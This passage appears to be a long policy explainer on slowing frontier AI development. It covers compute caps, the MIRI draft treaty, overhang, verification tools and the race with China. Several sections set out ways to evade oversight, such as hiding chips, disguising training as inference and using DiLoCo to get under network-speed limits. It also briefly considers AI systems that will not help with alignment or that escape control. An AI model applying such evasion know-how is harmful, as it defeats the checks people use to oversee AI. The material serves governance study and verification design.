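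Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would combine the waiting period with the government's power to block models, which requires officials to judge whether a model is safe. He has conceded that limits on inputs such as compute may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The AI Futures Project accepts some gaming in exchange for a number that auditors can check. It credits Hubinger, who in 2023 defended company promises to stop at set thresholds, with the idea of a minimum share for safety research. Such a share guarantees some safety work without anyone having to judge whether a particular model is safe, but it cannot stop an unsafe model.

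The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, is more reluctant to slow anything down. It wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be likely to pose severe risks, and to set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute from the risky work to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

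A rule of this kind could attract people who disagree about whether AI will ever automate its own research, because even someone who thinks it never will can agree to a limit that applies only if it does. IFP also fears that if nobody prepares, a serious incident will lead to a much cruder policy, such as the proposed ban on new data centres.

IFP wants any early measure to target only serious and irreversible harm, interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if the danger never comes. It also wants the measure to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating powers that officials are likely to misuse. A waiting period meets these standards well because customers can use a new model immediately. The 15% cap would increase the compute available to customers, but it would cut most of a company's capability research even if the danger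 turned out to be small.

The weakness of the if-then approach is that nobody has set the thresholds, and IFP asks how long policymakers have if progress remains exponential. Its report cited August benchmark data in which Epoch AI found no recent acceleration. But by November, METR had reported a marked acceleration at Anthropic, and Cotra thought the company had already crossed its own threshold. If Congress had started negotiating a threshold at that level in August, a company might have passed it before the bill reached a vote.

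## How would a cap on training compute work?

Under a cap on training compute, governments agree on a maximum number of operations, and nobody may carry out a training run that exceeds it. This forbids the largest models, whereas a company that obeys a waiting period or a research compute cap can still train a model of any size if it waits long enough.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) wrote the most detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their fifteen-article draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

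### What the MIRI agreement would allow

The agreement has three limits on training compute. The times in the table are based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

| Operations | Rule | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Smaller runs are free; larger ones need approval and supervision | 18 days | 7 hours |
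| 10²³ | Most that anyone may spend on further training of a model that already exists | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | Larger runs are illegal, with some exceptions | 5 years | 29 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | For comparison: 500 times the cap | About 2,500 years | 40 years |

The 29-day figure is 10²⁴ operations divided by the combined speed of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which gives 2.5 million seconds. A company with 100,000 such chips could finish the largest legal run in seven hours and the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about five months.

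The cap is therefore very low. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take six times the permitted compute. Several models that anyone can already download also exceed the cap, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Aguirre's proposed limit is a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model either, so they chose a cautious number. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that training methods will improve before any agreement takes effect, so the cap needs a safety margin.

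People could keep using existing models, including the current versions of services such as ChatGPT. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations in training by mid-2025, and governments could not recall the ones whose weights are public. Developers could build AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease or driving a car, and could get permission to exceed the cap for work that officials considered safe.

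Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies would still own their chips, and those with small clusters could use them remotely. The 16-chip limit supports the training cap because someone with fewer chips would need years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years, assuming faster, less precise arithmetic than the table uses. These limits would work only if inspectors could find the chips and tell training apart from ordinary use.

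### Who would decide, and in what order

An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body would run the system from day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. For a training run using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would show this body its code and data and use only training methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

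The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The need for consensus would let either government stop the other from loosening the cap when it became inconvenient, but also from tightening it.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think the threat is essential to the agreement.

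They accept that no government would sign it today, and sketch six stages that might lead there.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
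4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world uses the solutions to build superintelligence safely.

The cap would restrict nobody until the fourth stage. AI would continue to improve during the first three stages, and each improvement would make the eventual limit harder to set.

### Why a fixed cap gets weaker every year

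Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run at the cap after t years would achieve what now takes

10²⁴ × 3^t operations

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute does not pause AI development, even when it is lower than what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms still produce better models. After three years, developers could train models under the cap that would once have taken 27 times as much compute. In less than six years, they could train models under it that now take 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

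Better training methods may already have eroded part of the safety margin. On the same trend, a developer using the methods of December 2026 could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model as capable as one that needed over 4 × 10²⁴ in mid-2025, which is close to the amount used to train gpt-oss-120B.

Governments could lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, but it would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years and to 10²² after a little over four. The agreement now lets anyone use 10²² FLOP without asking, and 16 chips can do that much training in 18 days. Inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters, because in two and a half years one chip could do what 16 do now. Eventually, dangerous training would fit on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think nobody should.

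They therefore want to restrict research that makes the cap less effective. The ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across many small unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. It would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited work. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the cap could take about eleven years to fall to 10²², instead of four.

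Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and try to keep them narrow by exempting research on specific applications. But a method invented for one application may work for many others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from research on machine translation. By one estimate they cite, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. Another invention of that size could make the cap obsolete before officials had time to react.

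### What training compute does not count

Reinforcement learning makes the count ambiguous because the model writes text during training as well as learning from it. A model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations to write a token and 6N to learn from one. Suppose it writes 20 attempts of equal length at a problem and learns only from the best. For every token it learns from, training uses 40N operations for writing and 6N for learning. A regulator who counted only the learning would record 13% of the total, so a run that appeared to be exactly at the cap would have used almost eight times the cap.

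Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of training, but a treaty would also need to state whether the cap counts compute used on unsuccessful attempts, or compute an older, more powerful model uses to generate training data. The list of approved methods covers ways of generating data, so officials could use it to partly address the second question.

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, and this compute would not count towards the cap. Under the cap, a model with 20 billion parameters could train on about 8 trillion tokens. Writing a million tokens of reasoning would take it 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, so it could do this for 25 million problems before its inference compute equalled its training compute. OpenAI's perplexity measure misses the same advances. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of the problem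 in OpenAI's reasoning models, but thought their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

Scher and colleagues also assumed in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously speed up AI research much. METR's findings at Anthropic make that assumption doubtful. If AI now accounts for most of the acceleration there, as METR guesses, Anthropic could obey the training cap while using its existing models to look for better algorithms. The ban on research would forbid this, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to examine what the models were being used for. Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring would be more invasive and might become impossible as models improve. A government that adopted their plan in 2027 would probably have to add limits on the use of AI in research.

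A compute threshold works better as a trigger for reviewing a model than as a cap on training. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but among the best available ways to identify models that may need scrutiny. If a harmless model exceeds a review threshold, its developer faces an unnecessary review, whereas a cap would prevent the developer from training it at all.

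### Four other designs

An earlier draft treaty, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also has two main thresholds. Governments would regulate AI systems above the lower one, the Danger Threshold, and prohibit developing, possessing or using those above the higher one, the Moratorium Threshold. If governments set the higher threshold at 10²⁴ operations, people would have to give up many current models that the MIRI agreement would let them keep using. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would deal with dangerous models that already exist, but only if governments could find every copy.

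*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would build part of the cap into the chips. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, shut down unless its owner renewed a licence, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Governments would also track chips from the factory to the user and control their production and export. These measures could make an illegal training run physically difficult as well as risky, but several of the hardware controls are not ready for use.

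Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest how to keep the threshold up to date. Experts would meet regularly and give new models a broad set of tests. If a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, the experts would lower the threshold. The researchers don't trust tests enough to use them as the main limit, because no test covers every danger, but comparing models on the same test is easier. Experts would still detect a more efficient algorithm only after somebody had used it.

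The AI Futures Project would let AI become much more capable before stopping. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

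In Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, countries limit growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade scheme, in which governments fix the total amount of compute and companies buy and sell shares of it. AI development then pauses in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform top human experts. The economy still grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo's group puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. He thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they did.

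According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the treaty would slow the race while research on aligning and controlling AI continued. MIRI's team would stop much earlier, before AI can automate AI research, because a government can control a system with that ability only by monitoring everything it does. Plan A would pause well after that point, so a limit on training alone could not enforce the pause, but researchers would have far more capable systems to study. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough. They think early systems that can automate AI research might be unable to solve alignment or unwilling to help, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

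Forethought suggests two ways of restricting only those large training runs that aim at a dangerous ability, such as automating AI research. Under the first, companies would need permission for every large run, and would get it if they accepted oversight and promised not to pursue the prohibited abilities. Under the second, they could train without permission, but would be breaking the law if the resulting model was meaningfully better at automating AI research. The second is riskier because officials might discover the offence only after the model existed.

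The author compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which courts enforce even though no statute lists every kind of fraud. Only a few companies could afford such large runs, so supervisors could watch each of them closely. But a company can have an innocent reason to pursue a dangerous ability. Customers want models that write good software, and the same skill is useful for building AI. Prohibiting every large model that was better at programming would block one of the industry's main products, while allowing such models would let companies keep improving the ability that worries Forethought most.

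### Would progress arrive all at once when the cap ended?

Belrose's warning that capability would jump when a pause ended is known as the overhang objection. The concern is that chips and ideas would accumulate while the cap was in force, and developers would use them all as soon as it ended.

Suppose AI would become dangerous in three years without a cap, and governments impose a five-year cap. If no overhang builds up, AI becomes dangerous after eight years, five years later than without the cap. With a complete overhang, AI jumps when the cap ends to the level it would have reached by then anyway. It becomes dangerous two years late, and suddenly rather than gradually. An ability that would have appeared in the sixth year isn't delayed at all.

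A complete overhang is unlikely. Researchers often improve their methods by training large models and seeing what goes wrong, and a cap would prevent that training. The MIRI agreement would also forbid much of the research that would otherwise accumulate, and let the council limit how many chips factories make each year.

Under the MIRI agreement, a country might legally own a million chips to run existing models. If it broke the agreement, it could use them to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and estimate that if countries gave up their chips and chip factories, one country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to develop superintelligence. They decided to let countries keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and because they believe strict monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the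 rules could stop a violator in time.

Governments can reduce the jump by raising the cap gradually, as Finke suggests. If they tripled it every six months, the cap would take nearly three years to rise from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶, and they could stop raising it if a new model behaved badly. But no one has to follow the schedule if the agreement collapses. The overhang objection is therefore most serious for a long cap that doesn't limit chips or research and then ends suddenly.

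A known end date makes the problem worse. Finke notes that developers who expect a cap to expire can spend its last months preparing to expand, for example by building data centres and collecting training data. Governments might then have to restrict the preparations too.

### What should end a cap?

The agreement has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and agree that their methods work. Lifting them would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development carefully.

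Past treaties offer little help in deciding when a cap on training compute should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mostly explain how a country can leave.

He uses four standards, ranked by importance, to compare seven possible conditions for relaxing a cap. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to manipulate it. Sovereignty is how free each government remains to change its mind. The other two are whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

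| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Low to medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
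| Conditions to be decided later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in safety is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but nobody has a good test for it. One possible test is to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful answers. In one such trial, people spent 3,000 hours on a protected system, and nobody got a harmful answer to all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Another possible test is to require a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain completely. That is a long way off, since researchers could not reliably explain most of the weights even in the tiny sparse models described earlier.

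A period without accidents would be easier to confirm, but it would provide little evidence about the more powerful models that no one could build under the cap. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an accident.

Finke recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on them within the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire. Any country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke kept the notice period short so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

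The MIRI agreement requires three times as much notice because its drafters regard the departing country as the danger. If governments cannot agree under Finke's plan, one that wants the cap to end can reject every proposed condition and wait for it to end. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could keep the cap in force by refusing to relax it. MIRI's approach is safer if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, but a government may be reluctant to sign a treaty that its main rival can prolong indefinitely.

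## Could compliance with the limits be checked?

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures. This first step would not slow anyone down. A company could then prove that it was keeping to a cap on research compute, which no company can do today.

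The auditors would have to confirm that the company is using the chips they can see as it claims, and that it is not using any others. Even a small hidden stock could greatly increase the number of chips available for capability research. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and may use 15% of them for this research. If it hides another 5,000 and uses them all for capability research, it has concealed less than 5% of its chips but given its researchers a third more than the 15,000 they are allowed. Under the stricter minimum shares, which leave only 5% for capability research, the same 5,000 chips would double the number its researchers can use.

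Lifland argues that almost every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on this kind of checking, including limits that never mention compute. The only clear exception is a rule that all chips be switched off. To enforce a waiting period, for example, auditors must make sure that no internal job runs the new model, so they have to tell internal work from customers' work. They must also check that the company isn't getting its research done by a friendly customer with access to the new model, or by a rival's model. These checks don't help if the company can run the new model on machines the auditors don't know about.

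| Limit | What auditors have to observe | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | What every large group of chips is doing | Record experiments as customer service |
| Waiting period | Which model each internal job runs, and where outside users' results go | Have a customer run the new model and send back the results |
| Compute threshold | The total operations in each training run | Train at an undeclared site |
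| Share for published safety research | How much compute the work used, and whether the results are public | Publish the dull results and keep the useful ones |
| Required safeguards | Whether monitoring is on wherever the model runs | Turn it off on hidden machines |
| Ban on certain research | What people and AI models are working on | Run small experiments on a few chips |

Lifland wants auditors to watch research compute even if the government only delays training runs. Better methods would still accumulate during the delay, creating an overhang, and spies could steal them before the company got permission to train. He has only medium confidence in these arguments.

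Within one country, cheaper methods may be enough. A company that rented a secret data centre would have to trust its engineers, accountants and suppliers to keep quiet. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though it would still prefer auditors with extensive internal access.

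Cloud providers already hold much of the data needed to check compliance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They record which chips a customer used, for how long, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. If violations are rare, however, most of the jobs it flags could be permitted ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of the forbidden runs and 5% of the permitted jobs. It would flag 95 forbidden runs and 495 permitted jobs. A company that knew how the software worked could also disguise its runs.

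*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a stronger objection, for the case where the governments are adversaries. It argues that overall figures, such as the ratio of training to inference, reveal too little to catch a covert project, so inspectors need evidence about each piece of work. Lifland's disclosures would still be useful between companies that mostly intend to comply, but governments that expect each other to cheat would need equipment that makes records hard to fake.

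### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could stop its production. The technology to keep a global register of these chips exists, but no government runs one.

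Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this data, expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, which relied on public sources, located only 15% of the chips.

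Inspectors can look for large sites in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

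Electricity records have much the same limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts would be unusual for an office block, but not for a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

A lower cap on training compute leaves a larger safety margin, but inspectors then have to find much smaller sites. At the speeds assumed earlier, a site with 1,000 chips can reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and such a site is one-tenth the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find. The same site would need about 80 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷.

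A military could power a larger hidden site without using the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. They also cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site could do the work of more than 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

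### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they could attach network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Taps around a group of chips would give them a record of everything that went in and came out. They could then pick some jobs at random, run them again on a computer they trust and compare the results. If one job in 100 had a false record, rerunning 300 randomly chosen jobs would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false record.

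A complete copy of the traffic would contain customers' questions and possibly the model itself. Inspectors can avoid collecting it by storing fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal the data. The company would have to provide the original data only for the jobs selected for checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would record traffic in and out of a cluster, but the design is still schematic.

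Engineers are testing the parts at a small scale. Amodo, a hardware company, is combining network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including failures. Both companies would benefit from demand for these tools, but Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of scaling its 16-chip demonstration to 100,000 chips, and that the demonstration cannot check undeclared chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* raises more basic open questions, such as whether the light in an optical cable needs amplifying after a tap has split it.

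The processor could also report on itself. A secure processor holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about what it ran, such as which model was answering questions. Inspectors would check the signature and learn only what the statement contains. But the company has the chip in its own building and has unlimited time to tamper with it. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current AI chips provide few measurements that an outsider can trust, and a well-resourced owner can modify them. Both governments would also have to trust the chip's designer, and China has little reason to trust an American one. A tap is simpler, so two rivals should find it easier to inspect the same device.

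The least intrusive option is to convert machines to serve finished models but not train new ones. During training, copies of a model work on different data and have to share corrections to their weights after every step, whereas copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with one another. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, a group of chips in training exchanges roughly 10¹¹ bytes a second with other groups, while a group serving customers needs only about 10⁶. A limit on network speed between those two figures would cripple training without affecting ordinary service.

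They tested this on two computers with four chips in total. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the computers. Answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images reached about 700 kilobytes, so they set the limit at 1 megabyte a second. They then tried to evade it with DiLoCo, a training method in which each computer works alone for hundreds of steps before sharing anything. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the data came in bursts of at least 150 megabytes a second, which their monitor detected. If the limit had been enforced in hardware, sending 100 gigabytes would have taken more than a day.

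The prototype has serious weaknesses. It is software on the company's own machines, so the company could falsify the readings. Reinforcement learning might also get past the limit, because the model spends most of that stage writing answers, which looks like serving customers. Better versions of DiLoCo could need even less communication.

| Method | State of development | What inspectors learn about the company |
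|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Partial ownership records exist | How many chips it has, and where |
| Satellites and electricity records | In use, reliable only for large sites | The location and rough size of its data centres |
| Network taps | Small pilots | Potentially everything sent in or out, unless the system stores only fingerprints |
| Secure processors | Not yet trustworthy enough for use between rivals | Whatever the signed statement contains |
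| Network speed limits | Prototype on four chips | The amount and timing of its traffic |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, finds that even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would require major investment in equipment. Scher and colleagues also propose a crude fallback: if inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner switches the chips off and lets the inspectors confirm that they stay off. Governments could therefore enforce a limit at known sites even with poor verification equipment, but they would have to give up a lot of useful AI. Better equipment would let more of the chips keep running.

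### Why research is harder to check than chips

MIRI's agreement would ban some research as well as large training runs, so inspectors would also have to look for banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in four days, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of eight chips in the world.

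The task is less hopeless because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to find out which are worth using. There are also few people who can advance frontier AI, with Scher estimating thousands or tens of thousands. In a 2025 interview quoted on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could notice if several of these researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

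Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms: eight for detecting or deterring secret projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking the use of declared chips, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find a secret project. Whistleblowers need a reason to take the risk, so he suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to the informant's family.

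These methods are less suitable for a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek, which would probably obey the law but whose permitted work closely resembles the banned kind. For such companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read the company's code and report only that a program contained a new training method, so inspectors would not see the rest of the code. Other software would look for banned research in the questions that staff put to AI models. Embedded auditors would also help. America's nuclear regulator has used a similar arrangement since 1978, keeping full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant. A signed statement from five employees in different departments would be much cheaper, but would do little to stop a competent cheat.

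To address both kinds of violator, inspectors would review every training run on a large monitored cluster for methods that nobody had used before. A secret team might invent a method on eight chips, but trying to use it on a monitored cluster would expose it. The check fails only if the team also has a large hidden cluster. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

Automating AI research would make secret data centres even more useful. Hiding a project is difficult today partly because it has to recruit rare experts, whose friends and former colleagues may notice. If AI models can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Monitoring AI models raises fewer moral objections than monitoring people, but models are much easier to copy and hide.

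The methods for monitoring people are open to abuse. The draft treaty on the book's website would allow inspectors to track the employment and whereabouts of people who had worked on banned topics or were working on related ones. A government could use the same powers against dissidents, and Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. He also wants governments to research lie detection, although he admits that the reliability of polygraphs is unproven. He is unsure how well countries could verify a research ban. He guesses informally that outlawing the research would by itself reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of the earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law.

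### The closing window

All these checks become harder if governments wait. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He worries that they could lose this ability without noticing.

More efficient training is the most predictable cause. Barnett cites estimates that training efficiency improves between threefold a year, the figure in MIRI's draft treaty, and sixtyfold. Suppose training a dangerous model today would take 10,000 chips, about the number in the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. 1,000 chips could train it in the same time about two years from now at the low estimate, or less than seven months from now at the high one. With estimates this far apart, governments can't predict when dangerous training will fit in sites too small for satellites to find reliably.

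Spreading training across many sites has a similar effect. If methods like DiLoCo keep improving, a developer could train one large model on many small clusters, each of them legal on its own. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in an unmonitored cluster, lowering the number of chips allowed in one, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But lowering the chip limit would force inspectors to track more people, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

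Untracked chips make both problems worse. Smugglers leave few records, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Even if a complete register of new chips kept a hidden stock from growing, the stock could still become more useful.

Compliance becomes much harder to check once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous in itself or can build one that is. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor small clusters everywhere, not just the large ones used for training.

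He therefore ranks these losses by how easily governments could reverse them. They could repair monitoring equipment that somebody had learned to fool, but they would struggle to recover chips that had spread around the world. Undoing better algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible.

Barnett wants governments to start locating existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and fund research on monitoring. None of these measures would slow AI development. He argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That argument could justify almost any precaution, but most of these have few downsides. The exception is his proposal for new chips that work only if they can confirm their location, because a fault or a hostile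 software update could shut down legitimate data centres and the hospital systems that depend on them.

### A comparison with chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention faces a problem similar to one an AI agreement would face, because factories can use the same equipment to make pesticides and nerve agents. Member states declare their relevant activities, and international inspectors visit sites, read records and interview staff. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power.

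Chemical weapons inspectors have been much better at checking what governments declare than at finding what they hide. In 2023 they confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, had not declared everything, and international investigators later found that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. Auditors of AI companies would have the same difficulty finding undeclared chips.

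Nerve agents leave traces that a laboratory can find long afterwards, but a chip keeps no useful record of a training run once its memory is wiped. A company could wipe it in the few hours between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival, so inspectors would need equipment that had been recording all along. Inspectors can watch a tonne of nerve agent burn, but they could not be sure that a company had deleted every copy of a model. AI inspectors would also have to keep lowering the number of chips they considered dangerous, whereas the lethal dose of a nerve agent does not change.

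## Would a slowdown let China take the lead?

A company that slows down risks falling behind companies that don't. In the weeks before Anthropic announced its training delay, Google released four Gemini 4 models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A law covering every American company would address this problem within the United States, but Chinese companies could continue as before.

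Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their current lead. In that case, the slowdown would delay dangerous AI by only a few months, and the first to build it would be a less careful company or a government that already runs a high-tech surveillance state. President Trump opposes any slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

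In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These are good questions about today's models, but they have less force if AI systems are about to automate AI research, because systems built a few months apart could then be very different.

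The objection also applies only if China doesn't join the slowdown. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part.

### How far behind is China?

ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States, based largely on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

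| Question | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind is China? | 6 to 7 months, or about 9 counting unreleased models | ChinaTalk |
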